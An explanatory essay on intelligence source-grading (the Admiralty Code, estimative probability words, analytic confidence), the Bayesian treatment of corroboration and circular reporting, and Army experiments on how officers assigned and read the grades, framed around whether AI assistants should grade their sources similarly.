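# Should AI assistants grade source reliability and corroboration the way intelligence analysts do?

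## How intelligence analysts grade sources, reports and judgements

Intelligence services grade incoming reports with a two-character code called the Admiralty Code, or NATO system. A letter from A to F rates the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information. A report marked B2, for example, comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. When analysts write their own conclusions, they instead use standard words for probability, such as "likely" or "almost certain", and state separately how well founded each conclusion is. Both practices help readers who have to act on intelligence without seeing the evidence behind it.

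Users of AI assistants are often in that position. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can search the web and write a paragraph in which a claim from an official register looks much like a claim from one anonymous post. Whether assistants should grade their claims the way analysts do is hard to discuss without knowing what each of the analysts' statements means. Some of those statements overlap more than the official scales suggest at first glance.

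### The grade on an incoming report

The code dates from the Second World War. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty. Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* credits the system to the division's director, John Godfrey, on the word of Ewen Montagu, who served in the division during the war.

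NATO countries still use the code. The levels below follow *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2023 joint intelligence doctrine.

The letter rates the source. The best grade, A, is for a completely reliable source. B means usually reliable, C fairly reliable, D not usually reliable and E unreliable. An F means that nobody can judge how reliable the source is.

The number rates the information. A 1 means that other sources have confirmed it. After that, 2 means probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable. A 6 means that nobody can judge whether the information is true.

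Evaluators choose the letter, which grades source reliability, mostly by how accurate the source has been and how well its earlier reports matched those of other sources. For a human source, the Ministry also considers motive, expertise and access to the facts, and it treats media outlets as sources in the same sense as individual people. Radars and cameras get a letter too, based on what they can detect, whether age or faults have degraded them, and whether an adversary is feeding them false signals. A source with a bad record gets an E. F is not a lower grade than E, because it means the source has no record to judge.

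The number grades information credibility, which concerns one particular report. An evaluator can check the report alone for factual errors or claims that make no sense, but the Ministry considers comparison with other sources the best test in most cases. The evaluator looks for corroboration, meaning support for a claim from another source that did not get it from the first. The Ministry defines corroboration more loosely, as comparing intelligence from one source with intelligence from at least one other to identify common features or contradictions. It deals with independence in a separate warning about circular reporting, which happens when one original report returns by several routes and readers mistake it for several confirmations. This report uses "evidence root" for the original observation or record from which one or more reports derive. Ten reports with the same evidence root are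 one piece of evidence, so none of them corroborates another.

Versions of the code differ on whether a 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report. British doctrine defines level 1 as "confirmed by other sources". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (*AJP-2.1*, 2016), which a standards catalogue now lists as inactive, defines it as "completely credible" and doesn't mention other sources. A version in American use in the 1960s had "confirmed by other independent or reliable sources". Because of the "or", a reputable newspaper could count as confirmation even if it had copied the story. A reader can infer from a 1 under the British wording that somebody else has reported the same thing, but under the 2016 NATO wording only that the evaluator fully believes the report.

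In the British wording, level 1 describes the support for a report, while levels 2 to 5 describe how likely the report is to be true. Strictly, a lone report cannot get a 1 even if nobody doubts it, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

Evaluators must choose the letter and the number separately. NATO gives the reason: neither rating should influence the other. The UK Ministry of Defence adds examples of how they come apart. A source with a good history may make an honest mistake, or may have come under hostile control, and a source with a bad history occasionally turns up something true. So any letter can stand beside any number:

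- A1 is a report from a completely reliable source that other sources confirm.
- B2 is a report from a usually reliable source, and the information is probably true.
- A5 is a report from a completely reliable source whose content is nevertheless improbable, perhaps because it contradicts most of what the service already holds.
- E1 is a report from an unreliable source that other sources confirm. The source's history is still bad, but the reader need not depend on it for this particular fact.
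- F6 is a report from a source that nobody can rate, on a matter that nobody can check.

F6 looks like the bottom mark and isn't. The Ministry is explicit that such a report may still have value; the grade means that the evaluator lacked the evidence to judge, and the analyst who receives the report will have to do so. (In practice officers find the rule of separation hard to follow, as experiments with them show.)

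The Ministry tells staff to review old grades as new material arrives, because a report that looked improbable may gain credibility from a second source, and one that everyone believed may lose it. Review is especially important because the analyst who reads a grade is often not the person who assigned it and may have little else to go on. Some services replace the letters and numbers with a line or two describing what kind of source it is, what access it has and how its past reports have held up. NATO concedes that formal grading is not always necessary but wants analysts to go through the same evaluation mentally.

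### Words for the analyst's own conclusion

Ministers and generals seldom read individual reports with their grades. Analysts combine material from many sources into one account, which the Ministry says disguises where the material came from. The Ministry considers this an advantage because the account can then circulate more widely. It also requires staff to tell recipients when intelligence is uncorroborated. Beyond that warning, readers depend on how the analysts word their conclusion.

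The effort to fix the meaning of those words began with a misunderstanding. In March 1951 the American agencies issued an estimate telling senior policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Later experiments have found similar disagreement among readers of probability words.

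Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to give each expression a number. Their first attempt started from eleven phrases and attached odds to them, and they dropped it because the distinctions were finer than the evidence could bear. The second attempt started from the odds and kept only five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
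- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They kept the word "possible" out of the chart. They thought analysts should use it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and should never put an adjective in front of it. Kent noticed that the reporting grades broke this rule by placing "possibly true" at 3, in the middle of what is otherwise a scale of odds. He also saw a problem with combining qualifiers. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" literally means 75% of 75%, which is worse than 3 to 2 odds, although almost no writer intends that.

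Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the scheme. He called them the "poets", and at least one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that they had one very good argument: many readers are poets too, and will miss a writer's exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. A few offices put the chart on their walls, but Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

Estimative language, meaning standard words for probability with a numerical range for each, is now official policy in both the United States and Britain. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head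 of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads the government's intelligence analysts.

| US terms (Directive 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
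| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American ranges meet at their edges, so an event with a chance of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and 50% falls in one of the gaps, so the British yardstick has no expression for an even chance. Kent would have rejected both words of its term "realistic possibility".

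The 2016 NATO doctrine has a third scale, with five levels, on which "likely" covers 60% to 90%. A NATO analyst would therefore call an event with an 85% chance "likely", while an American analyst would call it "very likely" and a British analyst "highly likely". A reader who does not know which scale the writer used cannot tell what range of probabilities the term covers.

PHIA's reasons for not printing a number are that most judgements do not rest on quantitative data and that readers would take a figure such as 55% to be more precise than it is. The yardstick also helps writers be precise, because they have to pick a range and cannot rely on a vague "might".

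### Confidence as a separate statement

Analysts distinguish how probable an event is from how well founded the judgement about it is, which they call analytic confidence. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads knows a great deal about the coin, but someone could give a stranger's business the same chance of surviving the year while knowing nothing about it.

PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low by examining three things: the information base (the sources behind the judgement), analytical rigour (how carefully the analysts worked through that information), and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility matters because a sound judgement about a fast-moving situation may not stay sound for long. The analysts then add a short statement naming the main remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. PHIA's *Common Analytical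 Standards* (2025) asks for this alongside the yardstick, so a British assessment should carry both a probability word and some account of the quality of the evidence and analysis.

ODNI similarly bases confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the source material, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. It also forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a new sentence that confidence in this judgement is high, and why.

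Likelihood and confidence may not be fully separate. Kelly and colleagues point out that a 99% estimate leaves almost no room for error above it, so an analyst who calls something 99% likely but claims low confidence is being nearly incoherent. The two are easiest to distinguish in the middle of the scale, as in the coin example.

A second independent source can improve both a report's credibility rating and the confidence in a conclusion that draws on it. Under NATO's definitions, high confidence requires good information from several collection capabilities, while evidence that is credible but "lacks correlation" supports only moderate confidence.

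### Four statements about one factory

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a factory has closed, and the search returns five pages. One is a news agency report that the factory has closed. Three are copies of that report on news sites. The last is a local forum post whose writer denies the closure.

A source grade here would rate the news agency on how accurate its past reports have been, and the agency might deserve a B. The forum writer gets an F because the assistant can't look up any history for them. The three news sites have their own records, some perhaps excellent, but those records matter little for this story if the sites merely copied it.

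A credibility grade would describe the claim in the wire report. Under the British wording, the grade cannot be a 1, because the three reprints rest on the same evidence as the original and so confirm nothing. The forum post counts against the claim, and the Ministry tells analysts to evaluate contradictory information rather than discard it for being different. Choosing between a 2 and a 3 is a matter of judgement. The denial is also a report, so it gets its own credibility grade.

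The assistant gives one probability for its answer, however many pages the search returned. This is the chance that the factory has closed, given all five pages and anything else relevant, such as whether the forum post is older than the wire report. If the assistant says "likely", an American analyst would take that to mean between 55% and 80%.

The confidence level would describe the evidence behind that answer, which is one news report and one unresolved denial. Under NATO's definitions, this looks like moderate confidence at best. An analyst following the British style would add that a notice from the company could settle the matter.

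Suppose the company publishes such a notice, confirming the closure. The wire report moves up to a 1, and the probability and confidence both rise. The agency's letter grade stays about the same, because one correct story hardly changes a long record. Or suppose no notice appears and the user instead asks whether the factory will be open next year. The agency and its report keep their grades, but the assistant needs a new probability, and its confidence should probably be lower because none of the five pages is about next year.

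## What probability theory requires of a reliability or corroboration grade

A grade on a report is useful if it helps readers decide how far the report should change their minds. Probability theory measures this with the likelihood ratio. For a report that a factory has closed, the ratio is the chance that the source would report a closure if there had been one, divided by the chance that it would report a closure if there had not. Suppose a news agency reports a closure 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none. Its ratio is 4. (A real agency would raise far fewer false alarms, but these figures keep the sums easy.)

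*Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) uses the same ratio to work out how much trial testimony should count. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the testimony is worthless as evidence, because the witness was equally likely to give it whether or not the claim was true. Likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, although the wider use of probability in court is controversial.

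The reader also needs a starting estimate, called the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If the chance of closure was 20% before the search, the odds were 1 to 4. The agency's report multiplies the odds by 4, making them even. A report from a second agency with the same error rates and its own reporter at the factory multiplies them by 4 again.

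| Evidence | Odds of closure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three copies of one report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| One report and the forum denial | 1 to 2 | 33% |

In the factory search, the agency's story appeared on four pages. An assistant that treated them as four independent reports would put the chance of closure above 98%. The right answer is 50%. A site that reprints everything the agency sends would have carried the story whether or not it was true, so once the reader has seen the original, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.

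Often nobody knows whether the second report is a copy. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the second report appears 90% of the time when the factory has closed (always if it is a copy, 80% of the time if not) and 60% of the time when it hasn't. Its ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, which raises the chance of closure from 50% to 60%. This is less than 65%, the midpoint between the answers for a copy and for an independent report, because copies always agree with the original and independent reports sometimes don't. The agreement therefore raises the chance that the second report is a copy from one half to two thirds.

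To weigh the forum denial, suppose somebody would post one 30% of the time if the factory were open and 15% of the time if it had closed, and that the post doesn't depend on the agency's story. The likelihood ratio for closure is then one half, which lowers the probability of closure from 50% to 33%. Closure is now less likely than not, even though four pages report it and only one denies it. If the writer works at the factory, the chance of a false denial might be only 3%, which would lower the probability of closure to 9%. If the post is older than the supposed closure, it is weak evidence either way, and the probability stays near 50%. The writer's F grade is compatible with all three results.

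### When a second report adds something

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should side with the larger camp when experts disagree. He used Bayes' rule to show that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so their agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a news site that reprints four in ten agency stories to fill space, if it is as likely to pick a false story as a true one.

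A site that starts from the agency's story can still add evidence. Suppose it phones the factory before reprinting, and so carries 80% of the agency's true closure stories but only 40% of the false ones. Because it is twice as likely to carry a true story as a false one, its reprint raises a 50% chance of closure to 67%. Goldman therefore requires only partial independence. A corroboration label that counted only original observations would leave out the evidence added by the site's phone call.

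Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general and says that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. This objection doesn't affect the calculation for automatic reprints, which assumes that the site reprints true and false stories alike. Real sites are harder to classify, since an editor may use some judgement in choosing what to reprint.

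Sources can also rely on the same evidence without copying each other. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder inquiry in which one witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but none of the witnesses saw anything but the jacket, and the other two reports are guesses based on it. Similarly, three reporters might visit the factory separately, see the same locked gate, and each write that the factory has closed. If the gate is locked for a holiday, all three are wrong.

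*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) works through three cases in which the right response to a pair of experts depends on what the reader believes about their relationship. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a reader may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds the same view. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third parties. Goldman's caution seems the better default when an assistant doesn't know how two web pages are related, since even a 10% chance of copying cuts the second report's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.9.

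### Why text alone may not reveal a shared root

Suppose three sites each print only the sentence "The factory has closed." Each site may have phoned the factory, or two of them may have copied the third. The text is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule that uses only the text must give the same answer for both and will be wrong in one of them.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. A rule can recover the shared roots correctly in every possible case if and only if any two cases with the same visible text also have the same roots. This rules out a perfect method in general, but imperfect ones can still be useful. For example, two articles with the same unusual misprint probably have a common origin, and software that compares wording may do well on pages like those it was designed for.

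Adding a byline or a source note such as "from our reporter at the gate" doesn't remove the problem if the writer can make it up. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) distinguish the origin a text claims from an origin authenticated outside the text, for instance by checking a cryptographic code against a key the writer doesn't have. But authentication only establishes who sent the story. Two publishers can each sign their own article after getting the facts from the same press officer. To judge independence, an assistant would need to know where each publisher got its information. If it can't find out, it can still estimate the chance of copying and use a reduced ratio, as in the 60% example.

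Liu and colleagues point out that roots belong to particular claims, so one page may have several. A local newspaper might take its report of the closure from the agency but get the number of redundancies from its own interview with a union official. It would then corroborate the agency on the redundancies but not on the closure.

The number of roots is not enough either. Liu and colleagues show that four facts from two roots can form different bodies of evidence depending on which facts share a root. Suppose the evidence for a permanent closure is a locked gate, an empty car park, a cut power supply and the removal of the machines. One witness may have supplied the first two facts, which are weaker evidence, and another the last two, which are stronger. Or each may have supplied one weaker fact and one stronger one. If the second witness turns out to be lying, the reader loses both stronger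 facts in the first case but only one in the second.

### What a single letter leaves out

The letter rests mostly on a source's record, but the share of its past reports that proved true depends on how common the reported events are as well as on the source's likelihood ratio. The agency with a ratio of 4 will be right in 50% of its closure reports if it covers a region where 20% of factories close. In a region where 60% close, the same agency will be right in 86% of them and look much more reliable. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a Bayesian critique of the Admiralty Code, quotes a warning that some analysts may take reliability to mean the probability of the evidence given the claim, while others may take it to mean the probability of the claim given the evidence.

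A source can also have different ratios for different statements. Suppose a company spokesman announces a factory closure half the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there is none. His announcement has a ratio of 50 and would raise a 20% chance of closure to 93%. He also denies a closure 90% of the time when the factory is open and 45% of the time when it has closed, because the company wants to keep its customers. His denial would lower the 20% only to 11%, so no single letter fits both statements. Bovens and Hartmann draw a similar distinction between how reliable a source is overall and how reliable it is with respect to one report. A source that misses many events but never raises a false alarm is unreliable in the first sense and perfectly reliable in the second.

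The spokesman's case is partly about motive, which Schum and Martin separate from the ability to observe. A reluctant witness with poor eyesight can provide evidence as strong as that of an eager witness with sharp eyesight. Bias is also different from lying, since a defendant's friend may be biased towards saying something helpful and still be telling the truth. A reader who sees only a grade of C cannot tell whether the source is dishonest, careless or badly placed to know, and each problem needs a different check. Asking about the source's motives helps with possible dishonesty, and finding an eyewitness helps when the source was badly placed to know.

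"Unreliable" is ambiguous too, because an E could describe a source that answers at random or one that consistently lies. The random source has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can be ignored. The consistent liar, as Bovens and Hartmann note, is very informative to anyone who knows about the lying, because the opposite of what the liar says is true.

Even an honest source with a known error rate may not have a single likelihood ratio. Kawada and Kellis show that a single trust score is correct for a rational reader when a source spreads its errors evenly over the possible wrong answers. If a register gives the right month of closure 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other eleven months, an entry of "May" favours May over April by 99 to 1. If the same register's errors all come from late filing and are exactly one month late, the ratio is only 9 to 1.

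### What "confirmed" leaves out

Under the British wording, a report can get a 1 even if the sources that confirm it are poor. Suppose each of five independent sources reports a closure 22% of the time when there is a closure and 20% of the time when there isn't. If all five report one, the chance of closure rises from 20% to 29%. The spokesman's announcement alone raises it to 93%, but strictly it cannot get a 1 because no other source confirms it.

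The amount of detail on which sources agree also matters. In an example from Tucker, two people independently blurt out the same seven-digit code, although neither believes the guess is right. If each has a 1% chance of remembering the code and otherwise picks a number at random, one person's answer is right about 1% of the time. Two matching answers are right 99.9% of the time, because two random guesses almost never match. On a yes-or-no question, the same two people's agreement would be almost no evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses a related pattern, in which several independent witnesses to an initially less plausible story may deserve more confidence than witnesses to a more plausible one.

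When two reports match in detail, coincidence is unlikely, but the match may come from copying. If two articles both say that 212 people lost their jobs, that is strong evidence that the figure has a common origin, which might be the company's payroll or somebody's invention. Tucker therefore has analysts first establish a common origin and then trace how the information travelled from it.

Confirmation of a fact is also weaker than confirmation of a conclusion drawn from it. *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence* (Schum, 2005) separates the credibility of evidence from its relevance and from its force, meaning how strongly it points to a conclusion. Suppose the user really wants to know whether the factory's owner is insolvent, and that half of insolvent owners close their factories while one in ten solvent owners does. A closure known for certain would have a ratio of 5 for insolvency.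 One report of a closure from the agency has a ratio of only 1.9, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of 3.4. More reports of the closure bring the ratio closer to 5 but can never take it higher.

Schum and Martin call this cascaded inference, in which a reader reasons from the report to the event and then from the event to the question. They show that the event's rarity also matters. If only 5% of insolvent owners and 1% of solvent ones close a factory, a closure known for certain still has a ratio of 5. But the agency's report now has a ratio of just 1.1, because most of its closure reports would be false alarms. An assistant that infers insolvency from a well-corroborated closure should not give the inference the closure's grade.

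### Why the two grades cannot be independent

A report's credibility, meaning how likely it is to be true, depends partly on the reliability of its source, even though NATO wants evaluators to keep the two grades separate.

A source's estimated reliability also depends on what it reports. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare models in which a reader starts with separate estimates of the claim and the source, and each report changes both. In one of the models, due to Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either always right or answers at random. Suppose an unfamiliar website reports the closure, and the reader gives the site an even chance of being reliable. If random answers are "closed" half the time, the chance of closure rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance that the site is reliable falls from 50% to 29%, because the report was surprising. If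 the company then confirms the closure, the chance that the site is reliable rises to 67%.

The rule of separation still helps prevent double counting. Suppose an evaluator lowers the site's reliability to 29% because the closure seemed unlikely, then uses that figure to assess the same report. The chance of closure comes out at 31% instead of 43%, because the evaluator has counted the story's implausibility twice. Evaluators can avoid this by judging the source on its earlier record before they consider the new report. This keeps the two inputs separate, even though the final credibility depends on both.

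It isn't clear whether the number in the Admiralty Code rates how plausible a claim was before the source reported it or how plausible it is afterward. Tucker treats it as the first, a prior. On that reading, the number for the agency's story stands for 20%, and the reader has to combine it with the letter to get 50%. If the number already takes the agency's reliability into account, it stands for 50%, and a reader who combines it with the letter will count that reliability twice and get 80%. Tucker's main complaint is that the code lists two values and never combines them.

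### One number or two grades

One remedy is to combine the grades for the reader. Samet, who studied how US Army officers used the grades, proposed replacing them with a single number. For a user who only has to decide whether to drive to the factory today, the probability that it has closed is enough.

But a single number is hard to revise. Suppose an assistant reports an 80% chance of closure, based on two independent agency reports, and one agency then retracts its story because its reporter went to the wrong town. A reader needs to know how the assistant reached 80% to remove that report and go back to 50%, or to update their view of the agency for next time.

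The number also depends on the assistant's prior, which the reader may not share. Someone who lives near the factory and has seen the deliveries stop might already put the chance of closure at 60%. The agency's report should raise that to 86%, but they can't work this out from the assistant's answer of 50% unless they also know its 20% prior or the strength of the report.

Some evidence suggests that separating the parts also reduces mistakes. Schum and Martin asked people to assess trial evidence in several equivalent ways. When participants judged the testimony as a whole, they tended to double-count witnesses who said the same thing. This tendency disappeared when they judged the details separately, but the researchers then used a formula to combine their answers. Readers who see only the parts may combine them badly, so an assistant that shows how reliable its sources are and which ones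 share an origin should also give the combined probability.

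## Experiments with officers and analysts who use the two-part grade

In the 1960s the US Army began to study whether its officers could grade the source separately from the information, as the code requires, and whether officers who received the grades agreed on what they meant. Both questions apply to an AI assistant that used the code, because it would have to assign the grades and its users would have to interpret them.

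### Assigning the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined all 2,039 messages that two Army divisions filed during a seven-day field exercise. About 70% of the messages were intelligence reports that needed a grade. Half of these had none, partly because officers couldn't get the standard forms, according to Johnson, Halpin and Andrews (1981) in *Bibliography*, a guide to the Army Research Institute's publications. The findings on grading therefore come from roughly 700 reports.

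The officers who did grade their reports used very little of the scale. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) reports that the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6) in 87% of the grades. B2 alone made up 74% of all grades, and A1 and B2 together made up 80%. The 30 combinations in which the ranks differed made up the remaining 13%.

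Some matches would occur by chance, since most reports got a B and most got a 2. But if officers had chosen the letter and number independently, at the same overall rates, at most about 69% of the grades would have matched. The actual figure was 87%, which suggests that officers often let one half of the grade influence the other.

That isn't necessarily bad judgement. As Samet points out, an officer who has nothing to compare a report with can only go by the source's record, so a B source naturally suggests a 2. But the rules called for a 6. An older NATO standard, which Kelly and colleagues quote, assigned that grade to a report that offers no basis for comparison with the target's known behaviour. A fast-moving exercise would probably produce many B6 grades, yet B6 was among the 30 combinations that shared 13%. Many of the 2s may therefore have added no information to the B. The counts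 can't settle this, because they don't show which reports were true or which ones officers had managed to check.

Baker and Mace then compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the "school solution", the grades the instructors considered correct. The officers' letters for reliability differed from it about 15% of the time, and their numbers for credibility about 49% of the time. A flow chart that broke the decision into simple questions made no difference. The instructors' answers were not necessarily right, but trained people evidently found it much harder to agree on credibility than on reliability. The scale itself may be one reason. When Baker's team analysed the exercise grades, the letters seemed to measure one quality and the numbers several. This fits the British wording, which mixes confirmation with probability.

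In *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) took 40 messages from an American division's files on the Battle of the Bulge and had 55 enlisted intelligence analysts rate each one on 50 scales, including the two official ones. They then used factor analysis to find groups of scales that rose and fell together, and labelled the three groups that emerged accuracy, relevance and directness. Both official scales belonged mainly with accuracy. The analysts were apparently using the letter and the number to express much the same opinion about whether a message was true.

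Kelly and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that evaluators may use the source's reliability as a clue to the report's credibility, but not the reverse. This would help explain the matching grades in the field exercise, because an officer who chooses the letter first can then choose a number to match. An assistant that took the same shortcut would give the news agency's factory story a 2 as soon as it had given the agency a B, before checking whether anyone else had reported the closure.

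Halpin, Moses and Johnson repeated the rating exercise with 56 officers. Half of the test used the Battle of the Bulge messages and half used messages from an imaginary war in Europe. Johnson and colleagues report much the same structure in both halves, with truth as one major factor and relevance, importance and threat together as another. Both symbols in the official grade concern truth, so the grade doesn't cover the second factor.

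### What the grades meant to 37 captains

The first experiments on how people read the grades measured relative confidence. In 1967 Meeland and Rhyne asked people how much confidence they would place in reports with different grades. A B1 got six times as much as an F5, and an A on its own got as much as a C, a D and an E combined. These ratios show how readers ranked the grades, but not whether they thought a B1 report was 95% or only 60% likely to be true.

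Samet asked for the probabilities directly. The participants were officers near the end of the Army's career course for military intelligence. Forty-nine attended two sessions two weeks apart, but Samet excluded 12 of them because some of their answers were incoherent. Excluding them probably makes officers look more consistent than they were. The remaining 37 were all captains, and 21 of them had used the grades before the course, typically for about a year.

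The captains first took a short fill-in-the-blank quiz on the official definitions. They scored 64% on average. Those with experience scored 71%, and those without it 55%. They could consult the relevant pages of the field manual for all the later tasks, so the results below don't depend on memory.

One task consisted of 100 forced choices. The captains had to imagine that the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and that they had two reports, each naming a different camp as the target. The reports differed only in their grades, and in every pair one had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain chose the report with the better letter most of the time in both sessions.

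Another task tested whether the captains saw the two halves of the grade as independent. A fictional computer fault had deleted one half of a report's grade, and the captains had to estimate the chance of each possible level for the missing half (A to F or 1 to 6). Ten of the 37 gave all six levels the same chance, whatever the surviving half was, and Samet counted them as treating the scales as independent. But independence doesn't require the levels to be equally common, and in the field exercise they were far from equally common. Some of the ten may have been following the manual's rule rather than predicting what they would see in a real report.

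The other 27 expected the two halves of the grade to match. When told that the source had a C, they thought a 3 was most likely, and their estimates fell steadily for numbers further from 3. This agrees with how officers had graded reports in the field. With only 37 people, the true share who treat the scales as independent could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 43%.

In the main task, participants estimated the probability of an attack, given a report of one with a particular grade. Samet used all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, leaving out F and 6 because they express no judgement. Sixteen of the average estimates are below.

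| Source | 1: confirmed by other sources | 2: probably true | 3: possibly true | 5: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 96% | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| B: usually reliable | 92% | 81% | 67% | 31% |
| D: not usually reliable | 81% | 64% | 48% | 19% |
| E: unreliable | about 75% | 56% | 40% | 14% |

Moving down one number lowered the probability by about 15 points on average, and moving down one letter lowered it by about 7. When the two halves conflicted, a report from an unreliable source got about 75% if others had confirmed it, while an improbable report from a completely reliable source got 38%.

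The captains also judged each letter and each number alone, giving 86% for A, 18% for E, 93% for 1 and 21% for 5. The conflicting combinations look almost like weighted averages of these figures. Giving the number three quarters of the weight and the letter one quarter produces 37% for A5 and 74% for E1. Averaging doesn't explain the 96% for A1, which is higher than the figure for either half alone, or the 14% for E5, which is lower. In those cases the captains treated the second half as further evidence in the same direction.

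Giving the number more weight may have been correct. The Army manual defined it as the probability that the reported fact was true in light of all other available information, so it bears more directly on whether a report is true than the source's record does. How much the letter should add depends on whether the officer who chose the number had already taken the source into account, which the code leaves unclear. The reports were imaginary, so the captains' estimates couldn't be checked against the facts. The table shows that they took a B2 to mean an 81% chance that the report was true, but the share of actual B2 reports that prove true might be different.

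### Agreement on order, disagreement on amount

The captains' estimates varied widely around the averages. For E1, one captain gave about 35% and another gave 100%. They agreed most on A1, where estimates ranged from 88% to 100%. When they saw only one half of the grade, their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. In odds, 40% is 2 to 3 and 80% is 4 to 1, a sixfold difference. The lowest estimate for "confirmed by other sources" was 70%, below the highest estimate for "possibly true".

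The captains may have disagreed about the letters partly because they had different priors about how common attacks were. But their answers for the numbers varied about as much, even though the manual defined the number as a probability. Vague wording probably explains much of the disagreement.

Captains agreed much more about how to rank the grades. Samet compared every pair of captains' rankings of the 25 combinations and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reader can therefore use the code to judge which of two reports is better. It's much less useful for deciding whether a report is good enough to act on, which is what a user needs to know before driving to a factory that may have closed.

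Each captain was fairly consistent over the two weeks. The probabilities did not change significantly between sessions, and captains who often chose by the number in the first session tended to do so again in the second (a correlation of 0.74). They were less consistent from one task to another. A captain might, for example, choose the A3 report over the C1 report and later give C1 the higher probability. Kelly and colleagues report that when Samet compared the forced choices with the probabilities, about a third of the cases were either inconsistent in this way or ambiguous because the captain had given both grades the same probability. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

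### A single probability instead

At the end, Samet asked the captains what they thought of the system. Twenty-four of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge the source and the information independently. If they could have only one rating, all but two would choose the number over the letter. Twenty-one wanted to replace the two-part grade with a single scale. But more than 80% blamed the system's problems on officers who used it badly rather than on the scales.

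These answers are weaker evidence than those from the earlier tasks, because the captains had just seen a presentation of the group's results. Their rating of the scales fell after the presentation, from 1.18 to 0.46 on a range from −3 (very inadequate) to +3 (very adequate).

Unlike the captains, Samet blamed the scales. He proposed replacing them with one number for each report, the probability that it was true. The evaluator would base this number on everything available, including the source's record, other reports that agreed or disagreed, the military situation, and time and place. This would remove the words "possibly true", which could be taken to mean 40% or 80%.

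The proposal kept source reliability. The service would record how often each source had been right and update that record as reports proved true or false. The record would help staff choose sources, and would serve as the estimate for a new report when the service knew nothing else about it. Samet also suggested separate records for different kinds of information from the same source, so an agency might have one record for factory closures and another for redundancy figures.

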